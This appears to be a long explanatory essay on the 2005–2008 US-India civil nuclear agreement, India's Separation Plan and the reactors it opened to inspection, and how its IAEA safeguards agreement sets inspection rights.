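Most of India's reactors burned natural uranium from Indian mines, so the embargo did not directly cut off their fuel. In the mid-2000s the mines fell behind demand. Squassoni reports that India's uranium mill at Jaduguda produced 220 tons of uranium concentrate a year, while the 13 reactors that depended on it needed 300. The operator ran them at lower power to make the fuel last longer. Their output fell from 90 per cent of capacity in 2002–03 to 81 per cent the next year and 76 per cent in 2004–05. The fuel shortage is enough to account for the drop, since the mill was producing 73 per cent of what the reactors needed.

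A few years later the gap was wider. Arms Control Today put India's needs in 2008 as follows.

| Use | Tons of uranium a year |
|---|---|
| Power reactors | 430 |
| Two reactors making plutonium for weapons | 35 |
| Enrichment for submarine fuel | 10 |
| Total demand | about 475 |
| Mined in India | about 300 |

The government kept the two weapons reactors fully fuelled and let electricity production fall. New power reactors would soon raise uranium demand to about 600 tons. Unless India opened more mines or found a foreign supplier, it would have to shut about half of the reactors that ran on Indian uranium, or run them all at about half power.

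India was short of uranium because it had planned its mines badly, and because environmental campaigners and local governments were holding up new ones. It still had ore in the ground. Squassoni gives its reserves as 50,000 to 60,000 tons, enough to last a century at 475 tons a year. An official of the state power company told Arms Control Today that the shortage was temporary, and he may well have been right about the existing reactors. But India had about 4,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity and wanted 20,000 by 2020. Anil Kakodkar, who headed its Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Indian uranium could support only 10,000 megawatts until breeder reactors were ready.

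Tarapur had a separate problem because it needed enriched fuel, which Indian mines could not supply. In *International Nuclear Control Regimes and India's Participation in Civilian Nuclear Trade*, an article in an Indian defence journal, Balachandran (2005) asked whether the plant's two reactors could run beyond 2006 without imports. He thought only Tarapur's need for fuel, or the chance that a later American president would be less helpful, made a deal urgent.

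India could use foreign uranium only in reactors that it opened to inspectors. The condition was tolerable because India could not keep those reactors running at full power without imports. If it opened enough reactors and ran them on imported fuel, the power reactors it kept closed would need just over 300 tons of uranium a year by 2014, about what its mines already produced.

### What Washington wanted

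The American government's main motive was strategic. The Bush administration had been considering a partnership with India since 2001, and in June 2005 the two countries' defence ministers agreed on closer military ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*. American supporters of the nuclear deal often had China in mind. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* described India as a booming democracy next to a "less predictable rising power". When senators asked why such a partnership had to involve nuclear trade, Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, said India had made it the central issue.

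The administration also presented the deal as a gain for non-proliferation. It argued that decades of embargo had not made India give up the bomb and that India had mostly been careful about its own exports, so the United States would do better to have India as an ally. The United States also stood to gain commercially. In September 2008 India told Washington that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors.

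Critics in Washington favoured a partnership with India but thought the United States was conceding too much for it. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, suggested supporting India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council instead. Robert Einhorn, a former official, told Congress that several of India's promises were "simply reaffirmations of existing positions". India's embassy largely agreed, describing everything except the commitments on safeguards as existing policy. The administration wanted India to stop making material for weapons but, according to the Congressional Research Service, decided not to insist on it. It would probably have pressed harder if non-proliferation had been its first concern.

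### The promises of 18 July 2005

The two leaders met in Washington and set out what each side would do. The lists below follow the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh, 2005).

The United States would:

- work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with India
- ask Congress to change American law
- work with its allies to change the international rules, and encourage them to consider fuel for Tarapur quickly
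- consult its partners about letting India join two international research projects, one on fusion and one on new reactor designs.

India would:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, in phases, and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA
- place the civilian facilities under safeguards voluntarily
- sign an Additional Protocol covering them
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
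- work with the United States for a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it
- tighten its export controls and follow the rules of the NSG and of a similar group for missiles.

Bush agreed that India, as a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should have the same benefits as other such states. Manmohan Singh accepted the same responsibilities as countries "such as the United States". This wording mattered a good deal to a government that had complained of second-class status since the 1960s. Singh's office told Indians that there would be no discrimination between India and the recognised nuclear-weapon states.

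India could choose which plants to open to inspection, as the five recognised nuclear powers do, but the United States expected inspection of those plants to be permanent. The five powers' voluntary offers allow them to take a plant off the list again. Robert Joseph, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate that such an arrangement would not be defensible for India, Balachandran reports.

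### Five approvals

India would get no American fuel until five separate decisions had gone its way.

| Step | Who could block it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A US law permitting an exception for India (the Hyde Act) | Either house of Congress | The House passed its bill by 359 to 68 and the Senate by 85 to 12; Bush signed the law on 18 December 2006 |
| A trade agreement between the two countries (the 123 Agreement) | Either government | Both announced an agreed text on 27 July 2007 |
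| A safeguards agreement with the IAEA | India's government, or a majority of the IAEA's board | The board approved it by consensus on 1 August 2008 |
| An exemption from the NSG's 1992 rule | Any one of its 45 members | The group agreed in September 2008 |
| Final approval of the 123 Agreement | Either house of Congress | The House approved it by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13; it entered into force on 6 December 2008 |

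American law required Congress to act twice. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the agreement its name, sets nine conditions for nuclear trade with another country, and India could not meet the one on comprehensive safeguards. Congress first passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive that condition and overlook India's 1998 tests and its continuing weapons programme. Before using the waiver, he had to certify that seven requirements had been met, including a credible Separation Plan, the IAEA board's approval, progress on an Additional Protocol and a consensus decision by the NSG. Congress then voted on the finished agreement.

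The Hyde Act did not excuse any future test. It also barred most exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology, which fell short of the "full" cooperation promised in 2005. The act contained policy statements that annoyed many Indians, including one that if the United States stopped supplying India, it should try to stop other countries from supplying India too. When Bush signed the law, he said he would treat those statements as advice.

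### Fuel, and what a new test would cost

Indian negotiators wanted to prevent another fuel cut-off like the one at Tarapur. They obtained four provisions in Article 5.6 of the 123 Agreement, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007). The United States would write assurances on fuel supply into the agreement. It would join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA. It would support an Indian reserve of fuel to guard against any disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors". If supplies still failed, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. In return, India accepted safeguards "in perpetuity" on its civilian facilities, although in 1982 it had refused to let inspection outlast a thirty-year contract.

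The agreement has no clause on nuclear tests. Article 14 allows either side to end it for any reason on a year's notice, and to stop cooperating sooner if it decides that talks have failed. The two sides must take into account whether the circumstances behind such a step arose from a "changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. India could cite this if it tested after Pakistan or China did, but the United States would only have to consider the point. The United States could then demand the return of its equipment and material, and of any plutonium made with them, but it would have to pay their market value and give special weight to keeping India's reactors running. Safeguards would continue on whatever stayed in India.

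Under American law, if India tests, the president must stop nuclear exports unless he finds that stopping them would seriously harm American interests, and Congress can overrule him. The Hyde Act's policy would then have Washington discourage other suppliers from selling to India, while the fourth assurance would have it call them together to restore India's supply. The administration dealt with this conflict by reading the assurance narrowly. The State Department told Congress that it covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, and Bush described all four assurances as political commitments that were not legally binding. Indian officials read them more broadly. Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary, said that India was entitled to a fuel reserve for the lifetime of its reactors, and a spokesperson for India's governing Congress party suggested that this would keep the reactors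 running even after a test.

The American reading fits the text better, because nothing in Article 5.6 obliges the United States to deliver fuel. The 1963 agreement obliged it to supply fuel for thirty years, and Congress stopped the deliveries anyway. India gained more protection from being able to buy fuel from several countries and store it, because an American cut-off would then hurt only if the other suppliers joined in.

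### The fight in Delhi

India's Parliament had no vote on the deal, since an Indian government can make international agreements without one. But Manmohan Singh's coalition lacked a majority and depended on the Left Front, a group of communist and other leftist parties that opposed the deal. The Left Front threatened to bring the government down if it opened safeguards talks with the IAEA, so the government delayed the talks for months. In November 2007 the Left Front let them begin, on the understanding that the government would show the result to a joint committee before going further.

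The committee never saw the text. In July 2008 the government asked the IAEA to circulate it to the agency's board, and on 9 July four Left parties withdrew their support. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh called a confidence vote for 22 July. According to the South China Morning Post's *Singh king roars back*, opposition members waved bundles of cash in the chamber as evidence of vote buying, and the uproar drowned out Singh, who submitted his speech in writing. The government won 275 to 256, with ten members absent or abstaining, according to the Indian defence institute IDSA.

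The Left's main objection was that the deal would tie India's foreign policy to Washington's. It pointed to the Hyde Act, which required the US president to report to Congress on India's help in containing Iran's nuclear programme. Manmohan Singh answered in the speech he could not deliver, printed in the Lok Sabha's *Motion of Confidence in the Council of Ministers* (2008). He wrote that India's commitments were those in the 123 Agreement, not in an American law. He added that he had publicly called the invasion of Iraq a mistake, and that the NSG's consent would open trade with 45 countries, including Russia and France. He accused the Left of wanting "a veto over every single step of negotiations".

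He was right about the legal position, but the Left had a point about pressure. In January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, said that Congress would not approve the deal unless India supported the United States on Iran at the IAEA. India voted with the United States a few days later, as it had the previous September. Indian officials gave their own reasons for the September vote, and India might have voted the same way without the deal.

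The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had ordered the 1998 tests, was more worried about India's freedom to test again. Manmohan Singh replied that nothing in the agreements prevented further tests and that India had committed itself only to a voluntary moratorium. Manish Tewari, then a spokesman for the Congress party and later the member who addressed the UN in 2026, said that India was "ready to test not once, not twice but a hundred times". India did keep the right to test, but the BJP was correct that the deal gave India more to lose by using it. The more reactors India ran on foreign fuel, the more a test would hurt it if suppliers reacted as they had after 1974. The BJP said in opposition that it would renegotiate the agreement, but kept it after returning to power in 2014.

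Several retired heads of India's nuclear establishment appealed to Parliament in August 2006. They wanted India to remain free to make material for weapons, and to accept inspection only after other countries had lifted their trade restrictions. Manmohan Singh told Parliament that month that India would accept no moratorium on producing such material. The worry about unreliable suppliers was harder to answer and outlasted the negotiations. The strategist Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, still objected that Washington could unilaterally suspend fuel supplies or all cooperation. The government's best protection was its control over the list of facilities. In July 2008 Kakodkar said that India would count a plant as civilian only if it benefited from full nuclear cooperation.

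## How India chose which facilities to open

Manmohan Singh presented the Separation Plan to Parliament in two parts. On 7 March 2006, five days after he and Bush announced it, he said India would open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors. On 11 May he named the reactors and added dates. The complete text, the Government of India's *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006), is mostly a list of plants, but it begins with some paragraphs on how India chose them.

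Choosing the facilities was difficult because India had not built its nuclear programme to be split into civilian and military parts. According to the Indian government, India was the only nuclear-armed country that had not begun with a dedicated military programme. Its weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power, and some plants still served both purposes. India and the United States disagreed about which facilities should count as civilian.

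### Two ideas of a civilian plant

In November 2005 Robert Joseph of the State Department told the Senate that the separation had to be credible, transparent and defensible from a non-proliferation standpoint. This condition was partly legal, since Article I of the NPT forbids the United States to help India make nuclear weapons, and partly political, since the administration still had to persuade Congress and the other suppliers. Officials never explained in public what would meet the condition. Squassoni reports that as late as February 2006 Andrew Semmel, another State Department official, said nobody had defined the words yet, though he thought the number of facilities would matter.

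Squassoni describes one way to define a civilian facility, based on a briefing by Frederick Mackie of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A power reactor would count as civilian because it makes electricity, whatever else it could make, and so would the plants that produce, store and reprocess its fuel. By that standard, India should have opened all 22 power reactors and its breeders to inspection.

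India started with what its weapons programme might need and offered the rest for inspection. The "overarching criterion" was whether inspecting a plant would harm national security. A plant could go on the civilian list only if it no longer did "strategic" work, the government's usual term for work on weapons. Even a plant that did no such work stayed off the list if it was part of a larger site that did. The choice also had to be affordable, leave Bhabha's three-stage programme intact and be acceptable to Parliament and the public. The government rejected the American approach, saying that whether a reactor fed the electricity grid was "not relevant".

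The plan describes the selection as "solely an Indian determination". Anil Kakodkar had insisted on this in February, when the Americans wanted a say, according to Inter Press Service. In practice they had one, because Bush could refuse to submit the plan to Congress if he disliked it, and the two governments bargained for months.

Washington's demand that inspection be permanent may have made the list shorter. India had hoped to remove plants from the list later, but permanent inspection meant it could never use a listed reactor for weapons. Squassoni concludes that India's future weapons needs fundamentally guided its choices, even though Indian officials kept saying that the deal had nothing to do with weapons.

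Indian experts disagreed about how many reactors those needs required. Balachandran and others wanted to hold back a handful, preferably two to four. K. Santhanam, a former defence scientist, thought that two research reactors near Mumbai, CIRUS and Dhruva, could supply all the plutonium for India's weapons. K. Subrahmanyam, who had headed the board that drafted India's nuclear doctrine, wanted to build up the arsenal as fast as possible, so he wanted to open as many power reactors to inspection as he could. Those reactors would burn imported uranium, and India could save its own for bombs. India eventually held back eight power reactors, twice the upper end of Balachandran's preferred range.

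### Fourteen reactors out of 22

The table gives the result, with capacities from Squassoni and dates from the plan. The government did not name the eight excluded reactors, so Varadarajan (2006), in *Nuclear separation plan*, identified them by removing the reactors it had named from the full list.

| Reactors | Capacity (megawatts) | Position before the plan | Year promised for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
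| Tarapur 1–2 | 320 | Already inspected | 2006 |
| Rajasthan 1–2 | 300 | Already inspected | 2006 |
| Kudankulam 1–2 | 2,000 | Under construction, inspection already agreed | 2006 |
| Rajasthan 5–6 | 440 | Under construction, closed | 2007 and 2008 |
| Rajasthan 3–4 | 440 | Closed | 2010 |
| Kakrapar 1–2 | 440 | Closed | 2012 |
| Narora 1–2 | 440 | Closed | 2014 |
| Madras 1–2 | 390 | Closed | None |
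| Tarapur 3–4 | 1,080 | Closed | None |
| Kaiga 1–4 | 880 | Closed | None |

The government told Parliament that the plan would raise the inspected share of capacity from 19 per cent to 65 per cent. The 65 per cent is correct, since the fourteen reactors accounted for 4,380 of the 6,730 megawatts, but the comparison overstates the plan's effect. The 19 per cent was based on the reactors India had in 2006, while the 65 per cent included those it was still building. The largest of these, at Kudankulam, were going to be inspected anyway. India had signed a safeguards agreement for the Soviet-supplied station there in 1988, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*. Without the Separation Plan, the inspected share would have reached 39 per cent once all 22 reactors were running.

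| | Reactors | Share of 22 | Megawatts | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already inspected or due to be | 6 | 27% | 2,620 | 39% |
| Newly offered | 8 | 36% | 1,760 | 26% |
| Kept closed | 8 | 36% | 2,350 | 35% |

India's new concession was therefore to open eight of the sixteen reactors it was free to keep closed. Those eight had 43 per cent of the sixteen reactors' combined capacity.

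The government asked readers to look at capacity as well as the number of reactors, because Indian reactors are small. Capacity is a reasonable measure of how much of the electricity supply inspectors would cover, but a poor guide to the risk of weapons. Almost half of the inspected capacity was in the two big Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Squassoni notes that India's heavy-water reactors are better suited to making plutonium for bombs, because the operator can change the fuel without shutting the reactor down. Eighteen of the 22 reactors were of this type, and the eight that India kept closed to inspectors had 53 per cent of the heavy-water capacity.

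India did not give a reason for each exclusion. The rule about larger sites could account for Madras 1 and 2, which stand at Kalpakkam next to the breeders and a reprocessing plant, but not for Tarapur 3 and 4, which share a site with two reactors that inspectors had been visiting for decades. Kakodkar gave an explanation that fits better when he told the Indian Express that some heavy-water reactors had to stay closed to inspectors because the breeders, which he also wanted closed, would need unsafeguarded plutonium as fuel.

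### The rest of the nuclear programme

The public argument was mostly about power reactors, but the plan also covered the plants that make, store and reprocess nuclear fuel. The table's list of what India offered comes from the plan, and its list of what India left out comes from Squassoni's survey of Indian facilities.

| Kind of facility | Offered for inspection | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel manufacture | Six plants at Hyderabad | The other plants there |
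| Used-fuel storage | Pools at Tarapur and Rajasthan | |
| Reprocessing | Tarapur, for part of the time | Trombay and Kalpakkam |
| Enrichment | None | All, including the centrifuge plant near Mysore |
| Breeder reactors | None | The test reactor and the 500-megawatt prototype |
| Research reactors | The fuel core of Apsara | Dhruva and Kamini; CIRUS to close in 2010 |

India opened very few of the facilities that can directly produce bomb material. Manmohan Singh (2006), in *Statement regarding the discussion on Civil Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, told Parliament that he had excluded the enrichment and reprocessing plants connected with the weapons programme. But the plan also excluded the reprocessing plant at Kalpakkam, which Squassoni lists as civilian. India would accept inspection of the Tarapur reprocessing plant in "campaign" mode, meaning that inspectors would be present only while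 the plant was processing batches of fuel from inspected reactors. Between those campaigns, the plant could separate plutonium without inspection.

The civilian list also included many facilities that inspectors had no reason to visit. India declared nine research institutions civilian, including a mathematics institute and the Tata Memorial Centre, a cancer hospital, and noted that all nine were irrelevant to safeguards. It also proposed to designate three of its six heavy-water plants as civilian but did not offer them for inspection. Heavy-water plants hold no uranium or plutonium, so even comprehensive safeguards would not have required inspecting them.

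When Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor, India promised to use it peacefully. In December 2005 Canada urged India and the United States to have it declared civilian and inspected, which would at last have honoured that promise. Opening CIRUS would have meant letting inspectors into the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the main site of the weapons programme, so India decided to close the reactor in 2010 instead. It also agreed to move the French-supplied fuel core of Apsara, its oldest reactor, out of the centre so that inspectors could see the fuel without seeing the site. Manmohan Singh said openly that he preferred these steps to "intrusive inspections".

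Varadarajan (2006) called India's promise to shut CIRUS a major concession to the United States, Canada and France, since India had just renovated the reactor. He also expected the government to build an entirely military replacement. India did shut CIRUS in 2010. That left Dhruva, which at 100 megawatts of heat is two and a half times as powerful as CIRUS was, and India reportedly plans another reactor of Dhruva's size on the east coast, according to *Countries*, a survey by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Canada got its reactor out of the weapons programme, but India kept the plutonium and never had to admit breaking its word.

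### The quarrel over breeders

By January 2006 the Americans had reportedly stopped insisting that India open CIRUS to inspection, and the breeders had become the main obstacle, according to *Safeguarding Breeder Reactors* (2006), a post on the American blog Arms Control Wonk. India had two breeders at Kalpakkam: a small test reactor running since 1985 and the 500-megawatt prototype, which it was still building.

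The United States argued that the test reactor had been connected to the grid since 1997 and that the prototype was effectively a power station. Japan and France had put their breeders under safeguards. Breeders can produce weapons-grade plutonium, so leaving India's out would make the plan hard to defend. The United States was also interested in working with India on new ways to reprocess fuel, and wanted the breeder programme under inspection if it did.

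Kakodkar, who ran both the civilian and the military programmes, publicly opposed this during the talks. In February he told the Indian Express that India needed the breeders both for long-term energy security and for its "minimum credible deterrent", the phrase in India's nuclear doctrine for an arsenal just large enough to deter attack. After the deal he gave a slightly different explanation, as Varadarajan (2006) noticed. He now said that the breeders depended on the few reprocessing and fuel plants India had, which also served the weapons programme, so inspectors who followed the breeders' fuel would end up in military plants.

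Kakodkar had another objection, which had more to do with status. India's scientists had developed the technology themselves during the embargo, and he thought a country the United States now called advanced should not have to open its research to anyone. This resembled the old complaint about unequal treatment, since the NPT required Japan, but not France, to open its breeders.

Manmohan Singh gave Parliament the mildest reason, that the breeder programme was still at the research stage and he did not want to burden it. A minister was more direct in a written answer in November 2006, the Government of India's *Inclusion of Fast Breeder Reactor in Military List* (2006). He said that extracting plutonium "intrinsically has strategic implications", and that India had kept the breeder off the civilian list to protect the autonomy of both its energy programme and its weapons programme.

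Each of these reasons would keep the prototype closed for a different length of time. If it stayed closed because the technology was immature, India should open it once it works. If the difficulty was shared reprocessing plants, India could solve it by building separate ones. But if India wanted the option of using the breeder's plutonium in bombs, the reactor would have to stay closed for as long as India kept that option. The prototype has now started up, which makes the immaturity argument much weaker, and India has still not opened it.

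The United States gave way on both breeders. In an interview a few days later, reposted as Frontline's *Of safeguards and India's needs* (2009), Kakodkar said that India could not have compromised. He may have been right about the politics, since it would have been hard to win support for the plan in Delhi if the head of the nuclear establishment opposed it. Bush called the plan a "good faith gesture" that he could take to Congress.

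### What critics made of the plan

Some critics had made up their minds before the negotiations ended. When Manmohan Singh mentioned 65 per cent in February 2006, Arms Control Wonk responded with a post titled *Sixty Freaking Five Percent?* (2006). Others thought the percentage hardly mattered. Robert Einhorn had told Congress in October 2005 that inspecting India's civilian plants would be mainly symbolic as long as India kept making weapons material. India would have little need to divert plutonium from inspected plants if it could make weapons material in uninspected ones.

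The government defended the plan at home with the same facts that American critics were complaining about. Manmohan Singh gave Parliament the assurances its members wanted: the plan put no cap on the weapons programme, left it enough nuclear material for present and future needs, and allowed India to build new military plants.

Another defence of the plan, meant for foreign readers, is that India's nuclear programme was so small that it could not afford to duplicate every plant that did both civilian and military work. India had 15 working reactors, against 59 in France and 104 in the United States. A. Gopalakrishnan, a former head of India's nuclear safety regulator, had similarly wanted certain fuel plants in Hyderabad kept closed to inspectors until India had built copies of them. The argument is sound for a shared fuel plant but weaker for Kaiga or Tarapur 3 and 4, which are ordinary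 power stations. India could have opened them without building anything, though it would then have lost the use of their plutonium for the breeders or for bombs.

I think most readers of the list would agree that Einhorn's word "symbolic" is a little too strong, because eight heavy-water reactors did become unavailable to the weapons programme.

India can no longer make plutonium for bombs in the facilities it opened without breaking its agreement with the IAEA. But the critics were right that the number of open sites is a bad measure of restraint. By Trivedi's 1967 standard, which put enrichment and reprocessing plants first, India opened mostly the less dangerous part of its programme.

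### The list from 2009 to 2026

India fell behind the promised dates at first because it could not list any facility until its safeguards agreement was in force, but it then moved quickly. The IAEA publishes the list of facilities with the date India gave notice of each one.

| Notice received | Facilities |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 and 5–6, Kudankulam 1–2, six fuel plants at Hyderabad |
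| March 2010 | Rajasthan 3–4 |
| December 2010 | Kakrapar 1–2 |
| December 2012 | Used-fuel store at Tarapur |
| March 2014 | Nuclear material store at Tarapur |
| December 2014 | Narora 1–2 |
| September 2017 | Kakrapar 3–4 |
| May 2018 | Kudankulam 3–4 |
| December 2019 | Rajasthan 7–8 |
| August 2020 | Fuel plant at Kota, Rajasthan |

India listed all fourteen reactors by the end of 2014, as it had promised, and listed Kakrapar 1 and 2 more than a year early. One of the fourteen, Rajasthan 1, has not run since 2004. India had also promised to list the used-fuel pool at Rajasthan no later than 2009, but it was still not on the list in August 2020. By then the list had 29 entries, 20 of them reactors. The IAEA published one more addition in January 2023.

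Since 2017 India has added more reactors to the original fourteen under inspection. Russia is supplying Kudankulam 3 and 4, so those had to be open to inspection. Kakrapar 3 and 4 and Rajasthan 7 and 8 are Indian designs, and India could have kept them closed to inspection. But the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* reports that up to 40 per cent of the fuel for reactors of this type is slightly enriched uranium, which India planned to import at first. It also reports that in 2017 the fourteen inspected reactors ran on imported uranium and the eight uninspected ones on Indian uranium.

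This suggests that India follows a simpler rule than the official criteria and opens a reactor when it needs something from abroad to build or run it. Kakodkar had said much the same in August 2005, when he promised safeguards on anything that came from foreign cooperation and none on research and development.

India had 24 operable reactors with a total capacity of 8,780 megawatts on 1 October 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *India*. Going by the 2020 list, inspectors cover 16 of them (67 per cent), with 6,380 megawatts (73 per cent of capacity). The 2023 addition could only raise these figures. Rajasthan 8, which started up on 30 November, is also on the list and will raise the inspected share of capacity to about 75 per cent once it supplies the grid.

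The share has risen from 65 per cent entirely because of new reactors. India has not opened any of the eight it excluded in 2006, which still have a capacity of about 2,400 megawatts. (Squassoni's figures add up to slightly less because they include an outdated figure for Madras 1.) The share can therefore keep rising while the closed part of the programme stays the same size or grows.

In December 2018 a member of India's upper house asked how many nuclear facilities were under safeguards and how many were not. The Department of Atomic Energy's reply, *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018), gave a total of 26 under safeguards. It listed the rest as eight working power reactors, four under construction and "all other nuclear facilities", with no total. The department said inspection would not harm India's security because India had offered only plants that it needed for energy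 and had designated as civilian. The reply is a fair answer to Indians worried about security, but a foreign government cannot work out from it what share of the whole programme inspectors see.

In 2006 India promised to open all new civilian reactors but kept the "sole right" to decide which ones are civilian, so it can keep a reactor closed by not calling it civilian. Its decisions on two pairs of reactors will show how it uses this right. In March 2026 it began building Kaiga 5 and 6, which are the same type as the inspected reactors at Kakrapar but stand beside four that it has always kept closed. The Press Information Bureau's *Nuclear Energy Technology in India* (2026) reports that India has also approved early work on two more 500-megawatt breeders. The government presents these breeders as part of its plan for clean electricity, which would make them civilian in the ordinary sense,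 but in 2006 it presented the prototype breeder in much the same way and kept it off the list of facilities it would open.

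## How the safeguards agreement works

The safeguards agreement India signed on 2 February 2009 named no plants. The IAEA's published text ends with an annex for listing facilities and the dates of India's notices, but the list is empty. The agency's board had approved the text the previous August, before India had formally listed anything. Board members knew about the Separation Plan, but they were approving procedures for whatever plants India later chose to add.

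In a note to its board, the IAEA (2008) called this an "umbrella agreement" and said that India had asked for it. India already had separate agreements for its foreign-supplied reactors, such as those at Tarapur and Kudankulam. Paragraph 22 allows the new agreement to take over from them if the other parties consent, and the old ones are then suspended while the new one is in force. Much of the remaining text was standard because the agency had used its existing guidance for item-specific safeguards. The agency expected inspections of the first new facility to cost about €1.2 million in the first year.

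Besides the plants on the list, the agreement covers nuclear material and equipment that India has bought on condition of inspection, and any nuclear material that a listed plant produces or uses (paragraph 11). It covers nothing else. Paragraph 5 forbids the IAEA to interfere when India uses material or technology that it has developed independently "for its own purposes", a phrase broad enough to include the weapons programme.

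### One reactor, from letter to inspection

Narora 1 is a 220-megawatt heavy-water reactor in northern India. India built it without a foreign supplier and could have kept it closed to inspectors, so every step towards inspection was voluntary.

Under paragraph 13, India first had to file a declaration of civilian facilities. The agreement sets no deadline for this. India had to file only once the agreement was in force and India itself had determined that "all conditions conducive to the accomplishment of the objective" were in place. One stated aim of the agreement is to open up nuclear trade. When the board approved the text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had not yet decided whether to allow that trade. If the group had refused, India could have withheld the declaration without breaking the agreement.

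To open a plant to inspectors, India must write to the IAEA offering that particular plant; the declaration alone isn't enough. Under paragraph 14(a), India makes the offer "on the basis of its sole determination". The plant joins the annex on the day the letter arrives. The IAEA can't turn it down or ask for a different one. India sent its letter about Narora in December 2014, the last month of the year it had promised, and the IAEA published the addition on 5 February 2015.

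India then had four weeks to send a list of all the nuclear material at the reactor. It also had to submit design information, which the IAEA reviews only to satisfy itself that safeguards can work there. Inspectors need to know, for example, how fuel enters and leaves the building and where a camera would have a clear view. They may ask for only the minimum they need. If India considers a drawing sensitive, paragraph 42 lets it insist that inspectors study the drawing in India and leave it there.

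Next, inspectors check that the plant matches its design. At a reactor already running, such as Narora, they do this as soon as they can. At a new reactor, they visit before it starts, and under paragraph 66 one visit should take place just before the chain reaction begins, if possible. The IAEA had plenty of time to prepare for Rajasthan 8, since India had listed it almost seven years before startup.

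India proposes a system of records, agrees on it with the IAEA, and keeps the records in English for at least two years. The accounting records show how much nuclear material the plant has, and the operating records show how the reactor has run. Inspectors need both because the amount of plutonium in used fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and at what power the reactor ran. An operator who wanted to hide some plutonium would have to falsify both sets of records consistently.

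India sends routine reports on the reactor between two and twelve times a year. It must also tell the IAEA without delay if it has good reason to believe that more material is missing than normal handling losses would explain. Inspectors may check the plant's books, stock, instruments and operations, but they may not run any equipment themselves or direct the staff to run it.

The plutonium made in Narora stays under safeguards after the fuel leaves the site. If India wants to send that fuel to an unlisted plant, such as a reprocessing plant, it must first notify the IAEA and wait for the agency to confirm that it has arranged inspection there. That plant then comes under the agreement for as long as it handles the material. Robertson and Carlson warn in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* that some exceptions to these rules could let civilian plants add to India's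 stock of uninspected material.

### How often inspectors may come

A ton of plutonium is far more dangerous than a ton of natural uranium, so the agreement does not set the number of visits by weight alone. Paragraph 115 converts each material into "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the rule is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

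Natural uranium, which contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, counts at a flat one ten-thousandth of its weight. The results for a metric ton of each material differ enormously.

| One metric ton of | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.1 |
| Uranium enriched to 4 per cent | 1.6 |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 810 |
| Plutonium | 1,000 |

Paragraph 67 sets the maximum number of routine inspections at a reactor. The limit depends on the largest of three quantities: the material at the reactor, the material that passes through it in a year, or the most plutonium it could make in a year. The IAEA gets no routine inspections if that quantity is 1 effective kilogram or less, and one a year if it is above 1 and up to 5. Each further 5 effective kilograms adds another inspection a year, up to twelve. Above 60, the IAEA has a right of access at all times.

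If Narora 1 has about 50 tons of natural uranium in its core, which is realistic for a reactor of this type, that counts as only 5 effective kilograms. The yearly flow of fuel is smaller. By Squassoni's figures, 13 Indian reactors together needed 300 tons of uranium concentrate a year, or about 23 tons each.

The eight heavy-water reactors that India kept closed to inspectors have a combined capacity of 2,350 megawatts and could make about 1,250 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014). At that rate, a 220-megawatt reactor of the same kind could make about 117 kilograms a year (1,250 × 220 ÷ 2,350).

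| Measure for a 220-megawatt reactor | Amount | Effective kilograms | Visits this alone would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the core | about 50 tons | 5 | 1 a year |
| Uranium loaded in a year | about 23 tons | 2.3 | 1 a year |
| Plutonium it could make in a year | about 117 kg | 117 | Access at all times |

The result does not depend on exact figures. The core would have to hold more than 600 tons of uranium to exceed the limit of 60, while the plutonium estimate could be cut almost in half and still exceed it. Used fuel stored at the site adds plutonium to the inventory, but the yearly production exceeds the limit by itself. At the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, 117 kilograms of plutonium would be enough for fourteen bombs.

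Access at all times is especially useful at a heavy-water reactor, because it can be refuelled without a shutdown. If inspectors came only once a year, with advance notice, they would depend entirely on cameras, seals and records for the rest of the year. Where inspectors have the right of access at all times, paragraph 60 lets them arrive without the usual notice, as far as effective safeguards require it.

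In practice the right is limited. India and the IAEA have to agree on how unannounced visits will work, and paragraph 57 requires the agency to keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. But paragraph 68 requires it to consider India's reprocessing plants, which are a reason to visit more often.

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it makes in India, according to Hiroshima for Peace, so outsiders can't judge the combined effect of these rules. Under Paragraph 8, what inspectors learn stays confidential, apart from summary lists of the items under safeguards, unless the board and every state directly concerned agree to publish more. The agency's older rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), contain the same restriction, so it was not a special concession to India.

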